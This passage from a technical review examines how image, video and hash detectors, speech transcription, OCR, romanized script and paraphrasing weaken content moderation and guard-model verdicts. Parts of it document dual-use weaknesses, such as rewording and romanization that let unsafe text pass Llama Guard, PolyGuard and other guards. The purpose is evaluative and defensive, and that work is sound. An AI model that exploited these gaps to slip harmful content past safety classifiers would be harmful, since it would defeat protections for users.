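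Two details of the set-up mattered a great deal. One was the neural network that measures the difference, either AlexNet or VGG-16. The other was whether the software resized each picture so that its shorter side was 512 pixels or cropped it at its native resolution. These are the AUCs:

| Network | Preprocessing | Original files | JPEG 70 | JPEG 50 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AlexNet | Resized | 0.740 | 0.757 | 0.762 |
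| AlexNet | Native | 0.735 | 0.708 | 0.693 |
| VGG-16 | Resized | 0.825 | 0.794 | 0.776 |
| VGG-16 | Native | 0.785 | 0.725 | 0.694 |

With AlexNet, the choice of preprocessing alone decided whether compression appeared to raise AUC or lower it. With VGG-16, AUC fell either way.

The real photographs in this collection were originally JPEGs and the generated pictures were PNGs, so Zhou and Wang saved every picture as a JPEG at quality 95 before compressing it further. This halved the apparent benefit for AlexNet, from 0.022 to 0.011. Nearly all the rest came from BigGAN, an older generator whose small pictures had been enlarged and became easier to detect after compression. The correction barely changed the AUCs on uncompressed pictures, so a team that checked only those would not have found the bias.

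Resizing had larger effects than compression for some generators. With VGG-16, AUC for BigGAN pictures was 0.911 after resizing but 0.528, close to guessing, at native resolution. For Midjourney pictures, it was 0.834 after resizing and 0.989 at native resolution. An operator who changes image size to save computing time could therefore get better at detecting one generator's pictures and lose nearly all ability to detect another's. Each figure is based on only 100 generated pictures, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

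Zhou and Wang do not report recall at a fixed threshold. Under the bell-curve model used earlier, an AUC of 0.825 corresponds to catching about 16% of generated pictures at a 1% false positive rate, and an AUC of 0.776 to about 10%. If these estimates are roughly right, the detectors were too weak to run without human oversight on a large platform even before compression.

### Detectors that hold up better

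Not every detector collapses. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DailyBench*, trained 14 detectors on 24,000 real pictures and pictures generated by Qwen-Image, then tested them on the output of seven recent generators. Accuracy here is the average of accuracy on real and on generated pictures, so guessing gives 50%. Six of the detectors show the range:

| Detector | Uncompressed | Quality 90 | Quality 75 | Quality 50 |
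|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FPD | 96.0% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 88.7% |
| Effort | 91.2% | 91.5% | 91.1% | 85.7% |
| NPR | 89.0% | 88.6% | unclear | 67.8% |
| DDA | 84.0% | 83.9% | 77.9% | 57.1% |
| UniFD | 79.0% | 78.2% | 78.8% | 70.9% |
| OmniAID | 73.6% | 72.5% | 73.4% | 73.4% |

NPR's figure for quality 75 is unclear because the paper's summary gives 77.7% while its detailed results average 88.7%.

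FPD, the researchers' own classifier, remained mostly accurate at quality 50, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 4% to 11%. Its accuracy fell by less than 3 points on pictures from Qwen-Image, the generator in its training data, but by 17 points, to 74%, on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5. OmniAID lost almost no accuracy, but it was wrong about a quarter of the time throughout.

Most of these detectors became seriously worse between quality 75 and quality 50. All six would have passed a test at quality 90, including DDA, which was close to guessing at quality 50.

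NPR also did better here than in *TextRich*, where the researchers tested the published version on a different kind of picture. A method's fragility can evidently depend on its training data. *GenImage* (2023), an earlier benchmark that supplied the degradation settings for *TextRich*, similarly concluded that the detector CNNSpot withstood JPEG and blur because its developers had trained it on compressed and blurred pictures.

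How much compression weakens a detector also depends on what the detector measures. UniFD, which puts a simple classifier on top of general image features from a large pretrained model, lost 8 points between the original files and quality 50, while NPR, which looks for pixel-level traces, lost 21. Wang and colleagues saw the same difference in their *RA-Det* experiments under much lighter compression, at qualities from 95 down to 85. NPR and FerretNet, which also looks for pixel-level traces, declined more clearly than UniFD.

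### Thirty-five transformations

In practice, pictures rarely go through just one transformation. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) introduces a collection of 1.43 million real and generated pictures and a set of 35 transformations, each with five strengths. They include blur, noise, cropping, colour changes, ordinary and repeated JPEG compression, and newer codecs that use neural networks. For each test picture, software picks one to five groups of transformations at random, applies one transformation from each group in random order, and usually shrinks the result.

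The researchers wrote the prompt for each generated picture from a description of a real one, so that real and generated pictures would show similar subjects and detectors would have fewer shortcuts. On a difficult subset, they compared detector performance on each picture and its processed copy. Average AUC fell from 0.87 on the originals to 0.65 on the copies for detectors they had trained on REALIS, and from 0.72 to 0.54 for detectors used as published.

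These averages overstate the damage from ordinary processing. Three of the 35 transformations are deliberate attacks or watermark removal, and the sampling rule applies one of them to about three in ten processed pictures. The ordinary steps are also harsh, since nearly half of the transformations are applied at the two highest strengths, and the mildest setting for a single JPEG compression is quality 45, which is stronger than anything in DailyBench.

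The breakdown by transformation is more useful, although every row also includes the effects of other steps. Mixed recompression, which puts a picture through two to five rounds of JPEG or JPEG 2000 compression, was among the most damaging treatments. Repeated compression caused large losses even at its lowest strength, whereas losses from a single JPEG compression grew with its strength. Changes to brightness, contrast and tone did less harm, as might be expected, since changing the brightness preserves most relationships between neighbouring pixels.

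Gushchin and colleagues also checked which errors increased at a threshold of 0.5. JPEG and repeated compression mainly made specialized detectors miss more generated pictures. Neural compression mainly made them flag more real ones, presumably because a neural codec rebuilds a picture much as a generator does and leaves similar traces. The researchers also asked vision-language models whether each picture was generated. After every group of transformations, these models flagged more real pictures and missed fewer generated ones, so an operator who measured only recall would have concluded that processing improved them.

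Processing also changed the ranking of detectors. DMID separated real from generated pictures better than UniFD before processing, but afterwards its AUC was about 0.63 and UniFD's was about 0.76. Anyone choosing between the two by their scores on clean files would have picked the worse one for processed uploads.

### AI-generated video

Video detectors have done better in the few available tests, perhaps because they can also use motion. *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* re-encoded its test videos with H.264 at CRF 18, 23 and 28. Performance hardly changed on one collection and declined gradually on another, where average AUC was still above 92% at CRF 28, the strongest compression.

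*CAM-VFD* (2026) tested heavier compression (CRF 32) and compared two detectors on the same clips. Its own detector was 83.9% accurate on videos from one generator and 91.6% on videos from another, compared with 69.0% and 80.2% for an existing detector, DeMamba. Strong motion blur reduced the new detector's accuracy more than compression did, to 76.7% and 86.0%. Such blur smears the changes between frames, while heavy compression seems to leave them largely usable.

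### Matching copies of known material

Platforms also use hash matching to find copies of known harmful files. A cryptographic hash no longer matches once software has re-encoded the file, because changing a single bit produces a completely different hash. A perceptual hash is designed to change very little as long as the picture looks the same.

PDQ, an image-matching algorithm that Facebook published in 2019, shrinks a picture to 64 by 64 grey pixels, applies the same cosine transform as JPEG to the whole picture, and keeps 256 of the coarsest coefficients. It records each coefficient as a 1 if it is above the median and a 0 if it is below. To compare two pictures, the software counts the bits that differ. Unrelated pictures differ in about 128 bits on average, and Facebook suggested treating a difference of 31 or fewer as a match.

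JPEG barely alters coarse coefficients, as in the change from 190 to 192, so re-encoding flips only the few bits whose coefficients were already close to the median. Moderate resizing is harmless for the same reason. But cropping, rotating or adding a wide border changes the coarse pattern itself, because it moves the content relative to the frame. The bits are also unreliable for pictures with little structure, such as a nearly blank page, because many of their coefficients are already near the median.

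Raising the limit above 31 would catch more altered copies but also match more harmless pictures. Even at 31, two memes that share a photograph and differ only in a small caption may match, even if only one caption is a threat. Changing the limit doesn't help detect new material, because a hash can match only what is already in the database.

Copies of the Christchurch video tested such systems on a very large scale. On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, killed 51 people and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Facebook said it removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours and blocked more than 1.2 million of them during upload. Up to 300,000 copies, or one in five, therefore got past the upload check and were removed later.

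Facebook counted more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video. Some people had edited it to defeat detection, while others had filmed a television or computer with a phone, or recorded their own screen, and shared the result. Filming a screen tilts the picture, adds a border and changes the brightness unevenly, all of which can alter a perceptual hash even when nobody intends it. Facebook's totals include both deliberate edits and these recordings, so the one-in-five figure is not a failure rate for accidental damage. Because screen recordings were especially hard to match by picture, Facebook also began matching the soundtrack.

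## What is lost when speech, scans and other scripts are converted into text?

Converting speech or a scanned page into text can erase the one word that made a message harmful, and a classifier that receives only the text cannot recover it. Transcription also removes nonverbal cues, such as an angry tone. The script a message is written in also affects detection. Two guard models caught about two thirds of harmful requests in Bengali letters but only about 40% of the same requests in Latin letters.

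### What a transcript leaves out

A speech recognizer such as OpenAI's Whisper converts the recording into a spectrogram, which shows the sound's energy at each frequency over time. A neural network then writes the transcript one token at a time, based on the sound and the words already written. When the sound is unclear, the model tends to pick a word that often follows the previous ones. This works well for ordinary sentences but less well for unusual ones.

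The network computes probabilities for many candidates, but the software normally passes on only one word. If "dirt" gets 52% and "hurt" gets 45%, the text classifier receives "dirt", with no sign that "hurt" was almost as likely.

Audio recordings contain evidence that ordinary transcripts omit, such as tone, whispering, sobbing and gunshots. "Nice house you have" can be a compliment or a threat, depending on the tone of voice. When two people talk at once, the transcription software may drop one of them or attribute a sentence to the wrong person. *Decoding disparities* compared four speech recognizers on conversations between home-care nurses and their patients. The most accurate one had an average word error rate of 59%. For utterances of fewer than five words the rate was 86%, mainly because the software assigned words to the wrong speaker even when it had recognized them correctly.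 Many threats are that short, and a moderator needs to know who made them.

Ye and colleagues estimated how much the missing sound matters on TikTok by giving a moderation model either a transcript or the audio itself, with the same metadata. They tested it on about 45,500 items for sexual violations and 117,000 for violent ones, drawn from three months of traffic in more than 100 languages. They measured performance by PR-AUC, which averages precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score roughly the share of harmful items in the data, here 0.12 for sexual violations and 0.08 for violence.

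| Input | Sexual violations | Violence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Transcript | 0.447 | 0.559 |
| Audio, language and vision model left unchanged | 0.488 | 0.562 |
| Audio, whole model retrained | 0.554 | 0.580 |

Audio helped much more with sexual violations, where the evidence is often in the voice rather than the words, than with violence, where the gain was small enough to be chance. For both kinds of violation, more than half of the improvement came from retraining rather than from the change of input. The experiment also can't separate the effect of lost tone from the effect of misheard words.

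Classifiers can also do better with transcripts than with audio. In *An Investigation Into Explainable Audio Hate Speech Detection* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2024), ten volunteers read 300 hateful and ordinary sentences aloud in silent rooms. Whisper followed by a text classifier labelled 77.0% of the recordings correctly, compared with 71.4% for a classifier that worked directly on the audio. The audio model was better only at finding which part of a recording was hateful. The sentences came from written posts, so the hate was in the wording, and the readers' voices probably added little. A transcript may therefore lose very little if the recording is clear and the harm is in the words.

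### Why word error rate misleads

Written as a formula, the word error rate (WER) is

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I count the replaced, dropped and added words, and N the words spoken. Every word counts the same.

Word error rate (WER), the standard measure of transcription accuracy, counts every wrong word equally, so it doesn't show whether a threat survived transcription. Suppose a 200-word voice message includes "I'll burn your car". A speech recognizer whose only mistake is writing "turn" for "burn" loses the threat, but its WER is 0.5%. Another that keeps the threat but makes 20 minor mistakes, such as writing "a" for "the", has a WER of 10%, which is 20 times worse.

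Conversion errors do more damage when the evidence is in fewer words. If each word has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a threat that depends on one word loses that word 10% of the time. If any one of three words would have been enough to identify the threat, all three will be wrong in only about one message in a thousand. This may explain why *Rate My Therapist*, a study of drug and alcohol counselling, could use transcripts full of errors to rate therapists' empathy almost as reliably as people did, since empathy shows in many sentences over a whole session.

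Longer transcripts don't always make classifiers more robust to transcription errors, though. *Affect Recognition in Conversations Using Large Language Models* (2023) found that these errors hardly affected emotion recognition, but made larger commercial models less accurate at detecting depression from long interviews. The paper attributes this to errors accumulating over the interview.

Two studies break errors down by the type of word affected. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026) sorts errors by whether they affect names, numbers, function words or other content. *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks* (2025) repairs one type of word at a time, such as nouns, and reruns the language model to see whether its output improves. A moderation team could use this repair method to learn whether its missed threats come from lost verbs, lost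 names or something else.

### Are harmful words harder to transcribe?

Miner, Haque and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the accuracy of automatic speech recognition for psychotherapy*, compared the output of Google's speech recognizer with human transcripts of 100 therapy sessions. The overall word error rate was 25%. Clinicians marked 97 sentences about harm to oneself or others in 20 of the sessions. The error rate for those sentences was 34%, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

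WER varied widely around the average. Half of the harm-related sentences had a WER of 16% or less, while the worst reached 100%. By a measure based on word meanings, the recognizer preserved harm-related sentences better than the rest, but some errors were serious. It transcribed "hurt" as "dirt" in "Do you have any plans to hurt yourself?" and, in a sentence about someone who was going to "appeal" something, it replaced "appeal" with "kill".

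Miner and colleagues also found that patients used the words "dead", "death", "depression", "died" or "suicide" 103 times, and that the recognizer transcribed 86 of these correctly. It also wrote one of these words 18 times when the patient had said something else. A keyword filter on these transcripts would have missed 17% of the mentions and flagged about as many false ones. The recordings date from 2013 to 2016 and recognizers have improved since, so the pattern of both missed and false keywords is more informative than the exact rates.

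In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) found a similar difference with newer software and much lower error rates. The larger of two Whisper models got 2.8% of words wrong in passages about self-harm, compared with about 1.5% in passages about violence, hate or harassment. The speech was synthetic and clear, so accents and noise can't explain the gap.

### How much do small errors change the outcome?

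The most careful paired test comes from medicine, where an "ambient scribe" transcribes a consultation and has a language model write the notes. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) added background noise to recordings of 272 simulated consultations, about 52 hours in all. They used Whisper for the transcripts and kept the language model, its instructions and its settings the same, so that only the sound differed. GPT-5.2 rated each set of notes from 1 to 5 against facts that physicians had checked, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as unsafe.

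| Steady background noise | WER | Unsafe notes |
|---|---:|---:|
| None added | 16.5% | 13.6% |
| Low | 17.3% | 27.2% |
| Medium | 18.0% | 25.7% |
| High | 20.6% | 40.4% |

Low noise added 0.71 percentage points to the word error rate and doubled the number of consultations with unsafe notes, from 37 to 74. Some of the errors were tiny, such as changing the "3 or 4 flights of stairs" a patient could climb to "three or four steps", or dropping a "don't" so that a denied symptom became a reported one. High noise raised the share of consultations with at least one wrong negation from 19% to 40%. Background conversation was far worse than steady noise, with two thirds of the notes unsafe even at the lowest level.

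Much of the damage was false alarms. Low steady noise produced at least one new false warning of a critical problem in 44% of consultations, although the urgency rating stayed the same in 93%. The 44% figure may exaggerate the effect, because it doesn't subtract false warnings that disappeared, and any small change to a transcript might add some false warnings and remove others.

The doubling shouldn't be read as an estimate for moderation, because a scribe's notes contain many facts that can go wrong, while a moderation verdict is a single decision. But the finding that WER gave almost no indication of the doubling still applies to moderation.

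Ivry and Watanabe tested a task closer to moderation. They had GPT-4o rewrite one turn of a harmless dialogue to make it unsafe, then had speech software read the dialogue aloud. Llama 3.1 8B scored the dialogue's safety from either the original text or a Whisper transcript. With the original text, the average score gap between safe and unsafe dialogues was at least 0.457 at every severity level. With transcripts from the larger Whisper model, which got about 2% of the words in unsafe turns wrong, the minimum was 0.282. The smaller Whisper model made nearly three times as many errors, but the minimum was almost the same, at 0.288.

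The loss of a few decisive words, the paper's explanation for the drop, is unlikely to account for all of it. If a turn has 20 words and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, two thirds of turns contain no error, yet the gap shrank by 38%. The researchers chose the judge's instructions separately for each type of transcript, which could have contributed to the drop, as could any change in the scores of safe dialogues. The results don't include recall at a threshold, so they don't show how many unsafe dialogues a deployed system would have missed.

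The same transcripts affected other judges differently. The minimum gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.08 to 0.015, while the gap for Qwen2.5-Omni hardly moved. An operator therefore can't infer the loss from the recognizer alone and has to test it together with the classifier.

Halama, Połys and Domańska (2025), in *Speech-based analysis of aggression in social content*, designed such a test for public places like airports and hospitals. They turned labelled offensive posts into recordings with simulated noise and compared how language models classified transcripts of different quality. Because they knew the exact wording of each post, they could trace a change in classification to the noise or the transcription.

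### Does better transcription improve moderation?

Ye and colleagues found a case where a model that recognized words better did not moderate better. They trained two versions of one audio-visual model with the same architecture and total training budget, one more on transcribing and the other more on identifying sounds and answering questions about recordings.

| Emphasis in training | Errors, clean English | Errors, 18 languages | Sexual violations (PR-AUC) | Violence (PR-AUC) |
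|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Transcription | 7.2% | 20.3% | 0.459 | 0.517 |
| Broader audio tasks | 7.9% | 29.9% | 0.565 | 0.580 |

The second version made nearly 50% more transcription errors across the 18 languages but was clearly better at moderation. Both versions judged the audio directly instead of relying on a written transcript, and time spent on transcription left less for other skills. The result is a reason not to choose a moderation model by its word error rate, but it doesn't show that accurate transcripts are harmful or how a better recognizer would affect a transcript-based system.

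Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, tested this more directly by correcting transcripts by hand. They used 1,954 English and Spanish recordings from MuTox, a collection of toxic and harmless speech. The automatic transcript was wrong for 21% of the recordings. With corrected transcripts, three text-based classifiers had somewhat higher F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. But the false positive rate for recordings that mentioned a demographic group, such as women or Muslims, barely changed, because the classifiers treated the mention itself as a sign of toxicity even when the transcript was correct.

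Bell and colleagues conclude that improving the classifier would reduce this bias more than improving the transcripts. Their evidence concerns false alarms, so transcription errors could still be a major cause of missed threats. A classifier that received both audio and text raised fewer false alarms on group mentions than a related text-only model. However, it had the lowest F1 of the four classifiers they tested, so an operator who chose it for its fairer treatment would have had to accept weaker detection overall.

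### Words that nobody said

Speech recognizers sometimes produce fluent sentences that have no basis in the recording. Whisper always predicts a likely next token, even during a long pause, when the audio contains little information about what that token should be. Koenecke and colleagues found in 2024 that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained invented text. According to *Calm-Whisper* (2025), 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence, made false associations or implied false authority. Invented text was more common for people with aphasia, a language disorder often caused by a stroke, whose speech tends to include longer pauses.

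Recordings without any speech are a bigger problem. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Barański and colleagues fed Whisper sounds that contained no words. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that the large-v3 model produced text for 40.3% of these clips, often expressions of thanks, filler words or phrases typical of subtitles. WER can't measure this failure because it divides by N, which is zero when nobody speaks.

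Most invented phrases are harmless, but some can cause false alarms. In Jiang and colleagues' test, the transcript of a conversation about an ankle included an invented question about blood in the patient's stool and a diabetes drug. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found invented sentences in the transcripts of 4 of 16 conversations. In one, an interview with a woman about her mother's death, the transcript added a sentence about a beloved wife.

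As a rough estimate, if 1% of transcripts contain invented text and 38% of those inventions are harmful, 99,000 harmless voice clips would yield about 376 transcripts with harmful content that nobody spoke. The classifier in the earlier example, with a false positive rate of 1%, raised 990 false alarms. Inventions would probably add fewer than 376 to that total, because a threat classifier would ignore many of them, such as false claims of authority. The 1% invention rate also comes from recordings of people with and without aphasia, not from voice chat.

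Newer systems reduce the problem. *Calm-Whisper* cut invented text on non-speech sounds by more than 80% with no loss of accuracy on speech. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) produced no harmful inventions on the recordings where Koenecke and colleagues had found them, though it got stuck repeating itself on 10. Deleting any word timed at less than 50 milliseconds removed most of these repetitions. Barański and colleagues instead collect the phrases that Whisper invents most often and delete them from transcripts. This must risk deleting the same phrases when someone has really said them.

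### Scanning errors, typing errors and translation

A single wrong character can change every token in a word. Tokenizers usually have one entry for a common word and split unfamiliar strings into pieces. Optical character recognition often confuses letters that look alike, such as "m" and "rn". The splits below are illustrative, since each tokenizer has its own vocabulary:

| What the writer meant | Text after the error | Possible tokens |
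|---|---|---|
| murder | murder | murder |
| murder | rnurder (scanning error) | rn, urd, er |
| murder | mudrer (typing error) | mu, dre, r |
| burn | bum (scanning error) | bum |

A person reading "rnurder" may not notice the mistake. But the classifier processes the word as three pieces unrelated to the token "murder", so any weight it learned for that token no longer contributes to the score. Large language models can often infer the intended word from its neighbours, especially if their training data included similar mistakes. Small classifiers and keyword lists are more likely to miss it. "Bum" is even harder to catch because it is a correctly spelled word with no unusual tokens.

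Public tests of safety classifiers on accidental scanning or typing errors are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from language models answering general knowledge questions. *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions* (2024) trained a small model to imitate speech recognition errors, and tested three language models on questions with speech recognition and scanning errors. The language models' accuracy fell as the share of wrong words rose. A moderation model's accuracy would probably fall too, but the amount could be quite different, because one wrong word can make an exam question unanswerable, while a harmful post may contain several other clues.

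Machine translation usually produces fluent, correctly spelled text, but it may replace an idiom with its literal meaning. In French, "je vais te faire la peau" is a threat to kill someone. Translated word for word, it becomes "I'm going to do your skin", which an English classifier might well allow. A good translation system would get this common phrase right, but there is much less training data for slang in less widely spoken languages. There seems to be no public measurement of how many harmful messages a classifier misses for this reason.

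Translation also affects classifiers that never translate a user's message. Detoxify, one of the models that Bell and colleagues tested, was trained for languages other than English on comments translated by Google Translate. A model trained this way may detect insults phrased as a translator would phrase them but miss the phrasing people actually use.

### One language in two scripts

Bangla, also called Bengali, has roughly 250 million speakers. Online, they write it in its own script, in Latin letters, and mixed with words from English, Hindi or Urdu. The Bangla for "I will kill you" is "ami tomake mere felbo" in Latin letters. This version shares no letters with the Bengali-script one, so the two have almost no tokens in common, and "mere" is also a harmless English word. Romanized spelling varies, so another writer might spell "felbo" as "phelbo".

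In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) measured what this does to safety classifiers. They collected 10,245 Bangla prompts from six sources and rated each one safe, offensive, harmful or severe. A language model rewrote each prompt in Latin letters, and other software made a third version by replacing about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones. The test set had 2,049 prompts, 1,351 of them unsafe, and included every prompt in all three forms.

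Their main measure is the unsafe-as-safe rate, the share of unsafe prompts that a model labels safe. It is therefore 100% minus recall. The table shows this rate for the average of six general language models, for two of those models, for three guard models, and for the classifier that the researchers trained themselves:

| Model | Bengali script | Mixed | Latin letters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average of six language models | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% |
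| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4% | 47.3% | 49.1% |
| Command A+ | 49.2% | 57.9% | 87.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |
| BanglaShield | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

Romanization weakened detection far more than mixing in foreign words did. PolyGuard missed nearly twice as many unsafe prompts when they were romanized, and IndicGuard missed more than twice as many, even though it was built for Indian languages. Gemma 4 hardly changed, so romanization doesn't necessarily weaken a general model. Llama Guard 3 missed fewer unsafe prompts in Latin letters, but the comparison doesn't include its false positive rate, so it may have flagged more safe prompts too.

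Changes in the averages understate how often individual labels changed. When only the written form changed, the language models labeled 9% to 31% of the prompts differently. For Command A+, romanization turned 12.7% of all labels from right to wrong and 0.7% from wrong to right. These figures count changes among all four levels, including prompts that moved from "severe" to "harmful" and would still have been flagged.

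When Kabir and colleagues trained versions of their classifier on one written form at a time, little of what each version learned about recognizing harm carried over to a different script. They scored the versions with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four levels. The version trained on Bengali script scored 87.2 on Bengali script but 39.4 on Latin letters. The version trained on Latin letters scored 80.2 on Latin letters but 44.7 on Bengali script. Training on all three forms gave scores of at least 84.4 on each.

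BanglaShield's own miss rate of 1% or less would probably be higher in use, because its training and test data came from the same six sources. Also, 576 of the 698 safe test prompts were customer complaints that the researchers had used fixed templates to build from product reviews. A classifier can separate such complaints from requests for criminal help even if it is poor at recognizing harm.

Software produced the romanized prompts, and nobody checked them by hand. Real users spell less consistently, so their messages would probably be harder to classify. Some evidence from real posts shows a smaller effect. In *MUTEX*, Arshad, Saleem and Hussain (2026) trained a model to mark toxic words in Urdu and report that Roman script lowered its F1 by 3.2%. Their model learned from social media posts, which may have included romanized examples. The comparison also seems to use different posts for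 each script, so it doesn't isolate the effect of script.

A prompt that the guard misses does not always lead to a harmful answer, since a model that can't process the request may be unable to fulfil it. Without any filter, Command A+ complied with 32% of harmful and severe requests in Bengali script but 18% in Latin letters. GPT-4.1 mini's compliance rose from 44% in Bengali script to 53% in Latin letters. The risk is therefore greatest when the guard handles romanized text badly and the model it protects handles it well.

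### Who loses protection

Conversion to text loses more of some groups' speech and writing than others'. Ye and colleagues' production model had an error rate of 6.5% for English and 4.7% for Italian, but 45.5% for Arabic. The competing Gemma-4-E2B had a higher average error rate across 18 languages (16.0% against 13.5%) but made less than half as many errors in Arabic. A company choosing between the two by average error rate would have picked the worse one for Arabic speakers.

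Accent and dialect also affect transcription within a single language. Prompted by research on racial disparities in speech recognition, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) studied the effects on African American users in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*. Users described feeling excluded when devices misunderstood them. In *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, damaged names and severely garbled sentences often occurred together in transcripts of Nigerian speech. A moderator reading such a transcript may be unable to tell whom a threat was aimed at, even if the threat itself survived.

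Part of the cause is how companies prepare training data. Ye and colleagues describe filters that discard recordings when the transcript looks unreliable. Such filters tend to keep clear speech in widely used languages. If 10% of the raw recordings are in a minority language, and the filter keeps 20% of those and 80% of the rest, the minority language makes up only 2.7% of the training data. Giving its remaining recordings more weight can help, but it cannot restore a kind of recording that the filter removed completely.

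Platform-wide recall can hide much lower recall for one group of speakers. A classifier might catch 90% of threats when the decisive word is transcribed correctly and none when it isn't. If the recognizer loses that word in 20% of threats from a group that accounts for a tenth of all threats, but in only 5% of the rest, recall is 72% for the group and 85.5% for everyone else. Overall recall is 84.2%, so close to the majority's figure that the gap would be easy to miss. Testing each language and accent separately, for example with altered copies of the same recordings, would reveal the gap.

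Classifying audio directly doesn't guarantee equal treatment of languages either. Roblox's published voice model uses no transcript, yet its recall for Czech is less than half its recall for English.

A speech recognizer's mistakes can harm the recipient of a message as well as the speaker. When the recognizer garbles a threat, the recipient is left unprotected, and is often a member of the same language community as the speaker. The speaker is harmed when the recognizer inserts a violent word into a harmless message, which leads to a warning or suspension. That speaker's best defence is the original recording, if the platform has kept it.

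## Do verdicts survive repeated paraphrasing and summarizing?

Many verdicts change after a single rewrite, even when the meaning stays the same. In a test of six guard models, 36% to 75% of the responses a model had confidently labelled unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it labelled safe. Repeated rewriting may remove more flags, but it also tends to make the text milder, and a classifier is right to pass text that is no longer harmful.

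### Where innocent rewording happens

People and software often reword text for reasons unrelated to moderation. A writing assistant polishes a post, another user retells it in a repost, and a meeting app condenses an hour of talk into half a page of notes. Suppose a customer emails a help desk, "Refund me by Friday or I'll come round with a bat." The summary on the support ticket might read, "Customer is frustrated and wants a refund by Friday." A classifier that checks only tickets would miss the threat, and so would staff who read only the ticket.

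Asking an assistant for light editing may not prevent such changes. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that language models changed the meaning of essays far more when editing them than people did when revising their own. Heavy use of AI also moved essays from taking a side towards neutrality. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that rewriting made personal stories more abstract and distanced. Neither study was about safety classifiers, but a classifier may be sensitive to the changes in tone and wording that both describe.

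AI agents may also reword text when they compress a long history into a short memory, which then influences what they write next. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) studies how toxic influence persists in such memory, a problem that checking each message separately could miss.

### What one rewrite did to six guard models

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) measured how paraphrasing affects guard models that judge language models' responses. Their data came from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the responses and rephrased each one with instructions to keep its meaning and tone. The same model then discarded any paraphrase it judged to differ in meaning. Each guard model scored the original and the remaining paraphrases for safety from 0 to 1, with scores below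 0.5 counted as unsafe.

The label flip rate is the share of original responses with at least one paraphrase on the other side of 0.5. Pinneri and Louizos calculated it separately for originals that scored up to 0.25 (confidently unsafe), at least 0.75 (confidently safe) or somewhere in between (ambiguous):

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
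| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Flips among ambiguous responses are unsurprising, since a small change in score can move them across the threshold. But for unsafe responses, high classifier confidence did little to prevent flips.

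Formal wording can hide harm from a classifier. Llama Guard 3 8B scored "They should go back to their own country" at 0.02, but "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" at 0.50. A writing assistant that made this change would have raised the score to the threshold for passing.

Pinneri and Louizos also tested refusals that people had written and checked, so faulty automatic paraphrases can't explain every large change. Llama Guard 3 8B gave "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" an average safety score of 0.98. But in reply to one prompt, it scored 0.99 lower than the standard refusal, which means the guard rated a harmless change of subject as almost certainly harmful.

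The low flip rate for safe responses may not hold for harder material. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi tested five moderation classifiers on paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts from XSTest and a difficult part of OR-Bench. At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases. These rates are not flip rates, because the classifiers presumably rejected some of the original prompts too, but they show that a classifier can raise many false alarms on borderline text.

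### Why the flip rates are uncertain

The measure is strict because one flipped verdict counts against a whole set of paraphrases. If each set contained ten paraphrases, each with an independent 7% chance of flipping the verdict, the measured rate would be about 50%. An operator therefore can't tell from the table how many flags a single rewrite would remove.

The percentages for unsafe responses also seem to come from very few items. The paper gives no counts, but 35.71% is 5 out of 14, and 53.12% is 17 out of 32. Multiples of these counts would give the same percentages, so the true numbers are uncertain. If the smaller rate comes from 14 responses, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 61%, which is too wide for the table to rank the models reliably.

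Another weakness is that Qwen checked its own paraphrases. Pinneri and Louizos tested it as a judge on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. It accepted 301 pairs as equivalent, but 108 of them fell below the study's similarity threshold, so its precision was only 64%. Precision was probably higher in the main experiment, because most pairs in the test set were not paraphrases. Stricter filtering raised precision to 92% but discarded more than 90% of the genuine matches.

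Some of the published examples change the meaning. "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", and its safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The new sentence allows authorized people in, so a higher score is reasonable. The flip rate also doesn't use human labels for the original responses, so if a guard wrongly flagged a harmless response and then passed its paraphrase, the correction would still count as a flip.

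### Training a guard to ignore wording

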